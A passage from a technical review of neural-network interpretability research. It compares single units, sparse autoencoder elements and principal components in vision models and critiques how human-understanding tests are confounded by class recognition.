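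The confound is another reason for caution about such rankings. If two networks have equally understandable features, the one with more class-selective units could still score higher because people can more often answer from the class alone. Matching the classes should reduce this bias, but only to the extent that the program finds equally close matches in both networks.

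## Are learned directions easier to understand than single units in later layers?

Colin and colleagues found that people understood dictionary elements better than single units, especially in the last block of ResNet-50. They obtained these elements by matrix factorisation, one unit at a time. Most recent work instead uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which learns one large dictionary for a whole layer. Anthropic (2023) gave polysemantic units as the reason for looking beyond single neurons.

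### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two steps. The *encoder* turns a layer's activations *x* into a much longer list of numbers *z*, the *sparse code*, which has one number per dictionary element and should consist mostly of zeros. The *decoder* then tries to rebuild the activations from the code. In the simplest version,

*z* = max(0, *E*·*x* + *b*)

*x̂* = *D*·*z* + *d*

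where *E* and *D* are tables of weights, *b* and *d* are constants, and each column of *D* is one element's direction in activation space. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ·(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for every active element, so a larger λ gives a sparser code and a worse reconstruction. *TopK* autoencoders control sparsity directly by keeping the K largest numbers in the code and setting the rest to zero.

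Learned directions can separate features that share a unit. For example, a layer might have three units, the first of which responds equally to fish scales and tiled roofs. Scales give the activations (4, 3, 0) and a roof gives (4, 0, 3). In a TopK autoencoder with K = 1, one element could learn the direction (0.8, 0.6, 0) for scales and a second could learn (0.8, 0, 0.6) for roofs. When the picture shows scales, the encoder computes 5 for the first element and 3.2 for the second, and keeps only the 5. The decoder then returns the original activations, 5·(0.8, 0.6, 0) = (4, 3, 0). Each element is active for only one of the two pictures, although the first unit has an activation of 4 for both.

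The penalty on active elements can also merge features that a person would want to keep separate. Suppose that scales and water always appear together, contribute 3 each, and have directions at right angles. If all directions have the same length, two separate elements incur a penalty of 3 + 3 = 6, while one element halfway between them rebuilds the same activations with a penalty of √(3² + 3²), or about 4.2. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists merging among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several elements. Merging is a particular risk in later layers, because the features of a class tend to occur in the same photographs.

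### Do the elements become class detectors?

In a layer with complete neural collapse, an autoencoder would probably learn little besides classes, because all photographs of a class would produce nearly the same activations. One element per class could rebuild them, with only one element active at a time. Separate elements for scales and fins would require two active elements for a photograph of a fish. Real layers collapse only partly, so the elements could represent either classes or parts such as scales and fins.

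Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, measured this in DINOv2. They trained an autoencoder on each of its 40 layers and recorded which ImageNet classes each element was active for. They then found the smallest WordNet category that contains all of these classes and calculated

coverage = classes the element is active for / ImageNet classes in the category

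ImageNet has two classes of whale, the grey whale and the killer whale. An element that is active for exactly these two has a coverage of 1. An element that is active for grey whales and warships would have a coverage close to 0, because the smallest category that contains both is very large.

| Directions, all layers together | Number tested | Coverage above 0.75 | Coverage above 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
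| Single dimensions of DINOv2 | 61,440 | 0 | 0 |
| Random directions | 491,520 | 6 | 6 |
| Autoencoder elements | 491,520 | 593 | 479 |

At layer 24, most elements were active either for a single class or for many dissimilar ones. At layer 36, there were 90 elements that each exactly matched a group of several classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays. Some late elements are therefore as tied to classes as any unit, even in a model trained without labels. Classifiers are trained to separate classes, so such elements should be more common in them.

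Only about one element in a thousand had high coverage, but low coverage doesn't show whether an element represents a clear visual feature. A perfect detector of overlapping plates would have low coverage because it would be active for fish, artichokes and roofs. The autoencoders also worked on a summary of the whole picture, which probably favours whole objects over parts such as scales. The zeros for single dimensions are less informative than they look, because a transformer's dimensions are seldom exactly zero, so the result depends on what counts as active.

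### Predicting where an element is active

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether a short description of an element is enough to predict its activations. They trained autoencoders on three vision transformers and three sets of photographs, and used a language model in place of the human participant for the test. They divided each photograph into 16 patches, and a captioning model described the texture, shapes and colours in each patch. The language model read the captions and activations for five photographs that strongly activated an element, and described what the photographs had in common. It then used this description to predict the element's activation for every patch of ten other photographs, five strongly activating and five random. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations.

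Class knowledge helps less here than in the forced-choice test. All 16 patches come from the same photograph, so the word "fish" does not help someone pick out the patches that activate the element. Knowing the class would still help them tell the strongly activating photographs from the random ones.

For each type of autoencoder, the table shows the average over the nine combinations of model and photographs. The *matching pursuit* type chooses one element at a time, subtracts its contribution and repeats this 100 times.

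| Type | Elements active per patch | Variance reconstructed | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 93–99% | 0.26 |
| TopK | 20% | 90–99% | 0.08 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 89–99% | 0.35 |

Chiaburu and colleagues correctly conclude that good reconstruction does not make elements interpretable, but two of the three autoencoder types were hardly sparse. Each dictionary had 12,288 elements, and the standard type used about 6,100 of them at once to rebuild a list of at most 768 numbers. With so many active elements, an autoencoder can reconstruct almost anything without separating any features. The low scores of these two types are therefore weak evidence about autoencoders that really are sparse, and the sparsest type did best.

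The researchers also compared elements with single units, using DINOv2 and photographs of birds. In the final layer, elements of the standard type scored modestly higher than units (0.35 against 0.28), but a second measure, the similarity of the images that activate them, slightly favoured the units (0.060 against 0.050). The comparison is unreliable in the earlier layers because most units received no score, as their true and predicted activations were both zero throughout.

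In a small user study, 16 people with usable answers did the same task for two matching pursuit elements, looking at the photographs themselves. Most recognised that one element responded to tree branches and the other to water, even though neither stood for a class, since all the photographs showed birds. Their predictions had average correlations of 0.51 and 0.63 with the true activations, while the language model reached 0.66 and 0.88. But both elements were among the most strongly activated in the dictionary, and two are too few to represent the other 12,286.

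### Changing one attribute of a bird

Klotz and colleagues used existing human annotations instead of participants. In one collection of bird photographs, people had marked 312 attributes, such as a striped belly. For each attribute, the researchers looked for up to three elements in the final layer of CLIP or DINOv2 that were active for photographs with that attribute. They measured the match with a score that combines precision and recall.

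An element can match "striped belly" well without depending on the stripes, if it responds to a few species that account for most of the striped bellies. The researchers therefore had an image generator change a single attribute while keeping the same bird, pose and background. After manual checks, they kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures, along with 2,534 pairs of everyday scenes in which one kind of object disappears.

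Their score measures how often the matched elements switch in the right direction. In 100 pairs where a plain belly becomes striped, for example, the elements for "striped" might switch on in 40 pairs and off in 5, a net change of 0.35. The elements for "plain" might switch off in 30 and on in 10, a net change of −0.20. The score is the first change minus the second, or 0.55.

Trained autoencoders scored clearly above zero, while an untrained autoencoder and random activations scored close to zero. This suggests that training produces elements that follow particular attributes, to some extent. Klotz and colleagues also averaged the measure of how similar an element's images are over all elements. The average barely distinguished trained from untrained autoencoders, even though the measure had agreed with people's choices in an earlier study. The measure was designed for single elements rather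 than whole dictionaries, but this result still makes a high average hard to interpret.

Larger dictionaries sometimes matched the annotations better but responded less to the edits. For TopK autoencoders on bird photographs, the match improved up to 2,048 elements, while the response to edits peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. With more elements to choose from, the search may more often find one that correlates with an attribute without depending on it, such as an element for a species.

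Combinations of up to three elements also matched attributes better than the best single element did. When the researchers allowed up to 20, half of the attributes used more than five. Someone who examined one of these elements would see only part of the attribute, and people have much the same difficulty with single units. The experiment shows that trained elements are better than random ones, but not that they are better than single units, which it did not test.

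### Trained dictionaries and random ones

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in their work on language models, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They first generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of autoencoder reconstructed 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and TopK recovered 43%. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common. If late layers behave similarly, a dictionary could capture what most fish photographs share and miss a feature that only a few show.

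The researchers then trained autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-2B, keeping some parts fixed at random values or close to them. In one version, each element's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This version came close to normal autoencoders on the usual tests. It scored 0.87 on how well descriptions predict activations, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 on targeted edits of the model's answers, compared with 0.72.

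Korznikov and colleagues infer that passing the usual tests does not prove that an autoencoder has found a model's real features. However, the directions in this version were not entirely random. A cosine of 0.8 lets up to 36% of a direction's squared length (1 − 0.8²) change, and the encoder could learn without restriction. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder's weights and trained only the decoder and the thresholds at which elements become active, about 30% of the elements scored above 0.7. This fixed-encoder version did clearly worse, and it is more relevant to human understanding because a person in a forced-choice test sees only what activates an element.

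The test of descriptions also shares the forced-choice test's main weakness. For each element, a language model had to distinguish 50 passages that activated the element from 50 random passages that did not. The topic alone can be enough to do this, just as the class alone is enough to tell fish from dogs.

### Principal components in AlexNet

*Principal components* are learned directions that need not be sparse. The first is the direction along which a layer's activations vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared these components with the units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In their user study, people found the most important components significantly more interpretable than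 the most important units. Relatively few components also accounted for much of the variation in the activations and strongly affected what the network did.

This fits Colin and colleagues' finding that combinations of units can be easier to understand than single units. It does not conflict with Bau and colleagues' finding that randomly rotating AlexNet's units reduced the number of interpretable concepts, because principal components are computed from the data rather than chosen at random.

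Class differences could also explain part of the result. A classifier learns to separate classes, so the directions of greatest variation near its output probably distinguish broad groups, such as animals from vehicles. People would recognise such a contrast at once, without knowing which visual pattern produces it. A comparison with matched classes would show how much of the advantage remains.

### The case for single units

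The argument for learned directions assumes that single units are too mixed to study directly. Cammarata disputes this, mainly with evidence from the language model Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of the poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that these shares depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

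Cammarata attributes such mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it had combined unrelated features.

The essay's evidence from image classifiers is more relevant to class selectivity. Cammarata trained versions of the improved InceptionV1 that differed in size by a factor of 300. In small versions, one neuron responded to many kinds of car, while larger versions had neurons for particular kinds. If this holds generally, the class selectivity index of a late unit depends partly on how many units the network has, because a general car unit responds to several ImageNet classes and a unit for convertibles responds mostly to one.

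*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., November 2026), a more detailed study by Cammarata's colleagues, examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each piece of text. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those neurons raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, another model could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, but the comparison was with random text, so knowing the topic may again have been enough. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations word by word. Replacing the neuron with the simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing it.

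The result about weak activations comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement in 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed at a time fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so researchers have more neurons to examine in the largest model.

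Autoencoders no longer have a clear advantage in sparsity either. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe language models about as sparsely as autoencoder elements do. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center still objects that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the most advanced models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because knowing what each neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing what billions of connections compute.

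### From language models to image classifiers

Shone and Dunlap used a different method to find that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. They looked at what each neuron adds to a language model's output, as well as the text that activates it. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds the same word, "John", in two unrelated contexts, a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

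This approach would be less informative near the output of an image classifier. A unit in the last hidden layer contributes directly to the class scores, so examining its contribution means identifying the classes it supports. The fish-scale unit would support a coherent set of classes, such as goldfish, tench and other fish. But a unit for fins could support the same classes with similar weights, so we cannot tell from the unit's contribution which pattern in the photograph activates it.

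The 90% estimate does not apply directly to image classifiers either, because language models predict the next word from a huge vocabulary and have no fixed list of classes that could account for most of a neuron's behaviour. The retrained InceptionV1 is a closer comparison. Cammarata reports that nearly all neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret, but class-selective units are also most common there. A neuron whose images all show convertibles looks easy to interpret whether it detects the folded roof, the exposed seats or the whole car. Colin and colleagues' participants judged units from an ordinary ResNet-50 and VGG16, which lack Cammarata's improvements to the architecture. Those improvements might narrow the gap between units and elements.

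## Can human understanding be tested without the class giving the answer away?

Matching the classes of the example images weakens the class shortcut but does not remove it. Researchers can also measure how much the shortcut helps people, or use a task that doesn't involve ruling out a wrong photograph. Colin and colleagues did both in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*.

### How far elimination gets people

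They first repeated the forced-choice test on two of the networks from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. In an altered version, they replaced the images that excite a unit most with images from the middle of its ranking, around position 25,000 out of 50,000. They left the unexciting images in place. For the fish-scale unit, a participant might see dogs on the unexciting side and trucks, mushrooms and teapots instead of fish on the other. The screen then shows almost nothing about what excites the unit, so people who rely on understanding the unit should score 50%.

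People scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 (62 participants, 2,480 trials) and 53.6% on ViT-B/32 (46 participants, 1,840 trials). The 95% confidence intervals are 58.1–62.0% and 51.3–55.9%, so both scores are above chance. If people guessed whenever they could not rule out a photograph, they solved 20% of the ResNet-50 trials and about 7% of the ViT-B/32 trials by elimination.

These figures probably understate how much class knowledge contributes to the original test. In that test, someone who sees nine fish on the exciting side can also match them with the new photograph of a fish, but the altered version has no fish to match.

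### Does the correction reverse the ranking?

The original scores were 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues argue that the ranking reverses when each score is compared with its own baseline, because ViT-B/32 is 27 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 only 23. (With the exact baseline of 53.6%, the 27 becomes 26.4.)

Subtraction ignores the fact that a higher baseline leaves less room for improvement. ResNet-50 can rise at most 40 points above its baseline, and ViT-B/32 can rise 46.4. Dividing by this room gives

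ResNet-50: (83 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 57.5%

ViT-B/32: (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6) = 56.9%

which is practically a tie, with ResNet-50 still slightly ahead. Moving either baseline to the ends of its confidence interval changes these percentages by about two points, more than the difference between them.

The right correction depends on how often people identify the feature in trials they could also have solved by elimination. The table shows the share of all trials in which people would have identified the feature under three assumptions about this rate, if they otherwise guess.

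| In trials that elimination can solve, people identify the feature | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| never | 46% | 53% |
| as often as in other trials | 57.5% | 56.9% |
| always | 66% | 60% |

Subtraction corresponds to the first row and division to the second. The third row may be closest to the truth if units with clear categories are easier to understand and questions about them are also easier to answer by elimination. The control experiment cannot show which row is right, so the claimed reversal is not established. The experiment does show that elimination helps more with one network than with the other, so small differences between raw scores are hard to interpret.

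### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues then replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong photograph to eliminate. In one, people click where they expect the feature to be in a new picture. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words.

Both tasks use dictionary elements from sparse autoencoders trained on each model's last layer, so the results do not describe single units. The researchers sampled one photograph from each of 559 broad ImageNet categories. For each photograph, they chose the three elements that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction, excluding elements active on more than 10% of image patches. This gave 1,677 trials per model. Some elements were chosen for several photographs, so the trials covered between 545 and 1,305 different elements per model.

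For each element, participants saw a synthesised image, nine photographs that strongly activated the element, and a heatmap for each photograph. The heatmaps came from RISE, a method that repeatedly covers random parts of a picture to find which parts matter for the activation. If an element responds to fish scales, for example, the heatmaps should be brightest on the fish's side. The instructions also included a warning that the feature is not necessarily about the main object.

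The score for clicking, called *localizability*, depends on how the clicked pixel ranks in the new picture's heatmap. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the clicked one, and let *m* be the same share for the heatmap's average value. Then

score = 0.5·*p*/*m*, if *p* is below *m*

score = 0.5 + 0.5·(*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), otherwise

Suppose the average value ranks above 70% of the pixels, so *m* is 0.7. A click that ranks above 94% of the pixels scores 0.9, and one that ranks above 35% scores 0.25. A click on a pixel with the average value scores 0.5, which the researchers treat as chance.

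Averaging the formula over all pixels gives random clicking an expected score of 0.75 − *m*/2, or 0.4 in this example, rather than the 0.5 that Colin and colleagues claimed in an earlier version of the paper. When an element is active in only a small area, a few very high values raise the average above the value of most pixels. Random clicks then score lower, so people need to do better to reach the same score than they would for a spread-out element.

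The descriptions receive two scores. For *plausibility*, a program cuts out the 96-by-96-pixel square around the brightest point of each heatmap and uses CLIP to measure how well the description matches the nine squares. Scores range from 0.13 to 0.35, and descriptions paired with squares from a different element average 0.19. *Agreement* is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same element. It is computed with a language model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. The researchers collected about 900 descriptions per model, covering around 300 elements. Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

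### Results for six models

The researchers compared two vision transformers trained on labelled images, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, with four *foundation models*, general-purpose models that people adapt to many tasks. DINOv3 is the successor to DINOv2, and SigLIP, like CLIP, learned to match images with text. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the quality checks.

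The table gives the median scores, with localizability as a percentage. The last column comes from a shorter account of the clicking task, by Colin, Oliver and Serre, in *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (labels) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 | 78.2% |
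| ViT-B (labels) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 | 78.9% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 | 83.9% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 | 78.2% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 | 80.0% |

ViT-B scored significantly higher than all four foundation models, which are about the same size. None of the three scores of human understanding correlated significantly with classification accuracy or with either of two tests of how well a model separates objects in a picture.

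People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last in localizability and agreement. They may have recognised the object in the examples and mistaken this for understanding the element, but the experiment does not test this.

The size of the gap depends partly on the heatmaps. When the researchers scored the same clicks with heatmaps from another method, HSIC, every model scored lower. ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell below both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom, so their result is more secure.

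Plausibility depends somewhat on the model that measures it. With all six alternatives to the original CLIP scorer, ViT-B stayed ahead of the four foundation models and SigLIP stayed last. The order of the models between them was less stable. CLIP's elements scored above those of both DINO models with the original scorer but well below them with BLIP.

Sparse autoencoders can also produce different dictionaries from different random starts. A second training run recovered 50% to 84% of the first run's elements, depending on the model. Keeping only these elements changed each model's localizability by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored above the four foundation models.

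### Focal activations and broad categories

The strongest correlate of people's scores was *locality*, the degree to which an element is active in only a small part of the picture. The researchers calculated it from each heatmap as

locality = (√*n* − *A*/*B*) / (√*n* − 1)

where *n* is the number of pixels, *A* is the sum of their values and *B* is the square root of the sum of their squared values. A heatmap with four equally bright pixels has a locality of 0. If only one of the four is bright, the locality is 1, and if two are equally bright, it is about 0.59. The measure ignores whether the bright pixels are next to each other.

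Across the six models, locality correlated with localizability (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). A small highlighted area may make it easier to see what the examples have in common. If a heatmap covers a whole pond, the element could respond to the fish, the water, the reeds or a combination of them.

However, the same heatmaps also affect the scores, because they determine which clicks are correct and where the program cuts out the squares for plausibility. A square centred on the brightest point can contain all of a small feature but only part of a large one.

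Zimmermann and colleagues had found no such relationship within individual networks. They measured the local contrast of units' activation maps, expecting units with a clear peak to be easier for people to understand. The correlations with accuracy in the forced-choice test were weak, between −0.24 and 0.14. But that study covered single units, and its participants saw no heatmaps, so they could not easily have benefited from a small active area.

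People's scores also correlated with how well a model's similarity judgements match those of humans across broad categories. The test for this compares which of three different things, such as a buffalo, a spider and some grass, models and humans pick as the odd one out. Agreement on this test correlated with localizability at 0.84. Agreement on finer visual differences, such as between two kinds of butterfly, did not predict any of the scores.

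Six models are very few for such correlations. Colin and colleagues call the 0.84 a rank correlation, but it is the ordinary correlation between the published scores. The rank correlation is 0.77, which is not significant with six models. They also tested more than thirty correlations, so one or two would probably look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. They acknowledge that locality and agreement with human categories might also vary together, which would make it hard to tell which one matters.

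### Can the class still help?

If a task has no wrong photograph, people cannot answer by elimination, but they may still do well by recognising the class. The following argument is an inference from how the tasks work, and the study did not test it.

Suppose an element detects fish scales and the new picture shows a fish in a pond. The fish takes up the brightest 30% of the heatmap and its scales the brightest 10%, and the average value lies at the edge of the fish, so *m* is 0.7. Clicking anywhere on the fish scores 0.75 on average, while clicking on the scales averages about 0.92. Clicking on the fish would therefore be enough to exceed the median scores for DINOv2 and SigLIP.

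The heatmaps give people a way to do better. If they highlight the fish's side in all nine examples, an attentive participant has good reason to click there. To find out how much people used this information, the researchers would need a control group that sees only the new picture, or sees it with nine random photographs of the same class. They report no such control for either task. It could matter, because people reached 60% without any examples in the earlier experiment with covered photographs.

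The existing data might provide a partial answer, because each photograph comes with three important elements. If one element responds to a fish's scales and another to its fins, the researchers could score people's clicks for the scales against the heatmap for the fins. If people score almost as well on the wrong heatmap, they were probably pointing at the fish in general. If they score much worse, they have distinguished two features of the same object. This check would work only for elements whose heatmaps differ enough.

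A class name can also score well as a description. Colin and colleagues compared "stingray" with "stingray's bulging eyes" as descriptions of one element. With whole photographs, both had a plausibility of 0.312. With squares around the brightest point, the specific description scored 0.290 and the class name 0.261. The researchers use these squares to favor descriptions that do more than name the object.

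Even with the squares, the class name alone scored well above the chance value of 0.19, and slightly above the median for both DINO models and SigLIP. The chance value comes from pairing descriptions with squares from other elements, which mostly show other objects. A stricter baseline would pair each description with another element from the same class. This would distinguish "bulging eyes", which should fit only the eyes, from "stingray", which would fit the eyes and the tail about equally well.

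Plausibility also uses only the images that activate an element most. Like the precision score that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, it can therefore miss descriptions that are too broad. A photograph of a stingray from below, with its eyes hidden, would show that "stingray" is too broad, but it would not be among the nine images.

Agreement has a similar weakness. If three people all write "fish" for an element that detects scales, they agree without having identified the feature. If one writes "scales", another "shiny skin" and the third "fish", they agree less, even though two of them came closer to the feature.

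Class knowledge might therefore explain part of the supervised models' advantage. They learned ImageNet's classes directly, so their elements may follow objects more closely than those of DINOv2 or SigLIP, which would make them easier for people to point at and name. The correlation with broad human categories could have the same cause. To test this, researchers would need to measure each element's class selectivity and compare models on elements with similar selectivity.

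### Training a model on human judgements

Correlations across six models cannot show that agreement with human judgements makes elements easier to understand. In a workshop paper, *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) tested this more directly by comparing DINOv2 with a version that other researchers had trained further on human judgements of visual similarity. They used DINOv3 as a second comparison. The study used the same clicking task and analysed responses from 119 people.

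| Model | Agreement with human similarity judgements | Localizability | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 86.8% | 71.2 | 84.0% |
| DINOv3 | 87.8% | 78.1 | 83.9% |
| DINOv2 trained on human judgements | 95.5% | 86.8 | 77.0% |

The further training raised localizability by almost 16 points but lowered classification accuracy by 7 points. The retrained model was significantly easier to understand than both DINOv2 and DINOv3, which did not differ significantly from each other in this analysis.

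The result is surprising because the training used fine visual differences, and agreement on such differences had not predicted localizability across the six models. However, agreement across those models ranged only from 83.5% to 87.8%, and the retrained model lies far outside that range. A relationship could exist over a wider range without being visible in such a narrow one.

Agreement with humans may not be the direct cause either. Colin and colleagues observed that the retrained model's elements were active in smaller areas and depended less on the rest of the scene. If the training had made the elements more local for some other reason, people might have found them just as easy to locate. A third version of DINOv2, trained for as long on the same images but with randomly assigned judgements, would help separate these explanations.

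The retrained model was worse at distinguishing ImageNet's classes, yet people could locate its elements more precisely. This makes it less likely that people did better merely because the elements became more closely tied to those classes. But when an element covers a small part of an object, people can still find it easily by pointing at the object, so this study also needs a control without examples. The researchers describe the new elements as less visually rich, and people may find a simpler element easier to locate partly because there is less to understand.

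### What a within-class test would look like

A stricter forced-choice test would rank photographs within a single class. ImageNet's training set has about 1,280 photographs per class, so an experimenter could take the 10% of goldfish photographs that activate a unit most and the 10% that activate it least, about 128 of each. The examples and both new photographs would all show goldfish. Unlike the class-matched control, this test would not have to substitute other kinds of fish, because it requires only that some goldfish photographs activate the unit less than others.

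People might do worse simply because the two photographs differ less in activation, as in Zimmermann and colleagues' harder trials. The experiment would need comparison trials in which the weaker photograph shows another class but activates the unit exactly as much as the weaker goldfish does. The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of trial would measure how much the class helps people.

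People could still answer some trials by choosing the close-up, as they could with exactly matched classes. Edited pictures can isolate a feature better. For example, an experimenter could blur the scales in one copy of a photograph and the eyes in another, measure the unit's activation for both, and ask people to predict which copy activates it more. The blur could follow the outline of a feature, unlike the fixed square in the earlier experiment with covered photographs.

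Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, used generated pairs of this kind to help a language model, GPT-4.1, describe dictionary elements. An image generator produced two versions of a picture that were meant to differ only in the element's activation. GPT-4.1 wrote a description from several such pairs, then used it to predict whether the element would be active for new images.

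One of the three datasets contains only computer-generated faces. The description "face" would be useless there because it fits every picture, so this is already a kind of within-class test. The table gives a score that combines precision and hit rate, and guessing would score about 50%. The columns show what the language model saw as a contrast to the strongly activating images.

| Images | No contrast images | Random contrast images | Generated pairs |
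|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 62.0 | 65.9 | 67.2 |
| Tissue samples | 67.8 | 68.4 | 60.5 |
| Satellite photographs | 67.3 | 69.6 | 65.2 |

Generated pairs worked best for faces, where a generator can add or remove many of the features, such as glasses and hats. For the other two datasets, they worked worse than random images. Meissen and colleagues point out that a feature such as "open water" fills the whole picture and that there is no obvious version of the picture without it. Editing images would probably work better for a feature such as fish scales than for one such as a murky pond.

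For faces and satellite photographs, real photographs that closely resembled the desired contrast did even worse than random ones. The researchers infer that real pairs differing in only one respect are rare. A within-class test should therefore use both ordinary photographs, which show what the unit does in practice, and edited ones, which can separate features when a clean edit is possible.

The images that produce the strongest activations are not always the best examples. With the tissue images, one element seemed to represent pale staining, but empty slides activated it most. Descriptions for the tissue and satellite images were better when the examples came from a wider range of activations. A wider range might also help people in a forced-choice test, particularly if the test photographs don't produce extreme activations.

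Descriptions can also be tested within a class. One person would describe the unit, and another would use the description to decide which of two goldfish photographs excites it more. Someone given only the word "fish" would have to guess and would score 50% on average, but "shiny overlapping scales" could raise the score. This tests whether the description is useful without relying on CLIP to judge it. It is also cheaper than checking a description on a whole dataset, which Oikarinen and colleagues estimated would cost about $600 per description with three raters for each image.

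A low score on such tests would not always mean that people have failed to understand the unit. If a unit responds almost equally to every goldfish and to nothing else, "goldfish" is a complete description, and there is little left to predict within the class. When all classes are equally common, a unit's variation splits into two parts:

total variance = variance of the class means + average variance within classes

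For example, a unit's activation might average 3 for one class and 1 for another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 within each. The variance of the class means is 1 and the variance within classes is 0.25, so class accounts for 80% of the unit's variation. A within-class test covers only the other 20%. That share may be even smaller for some units in the last layers, since activations for the same class tend to become more alike near the output. Researchers should report it alongside people's scores.
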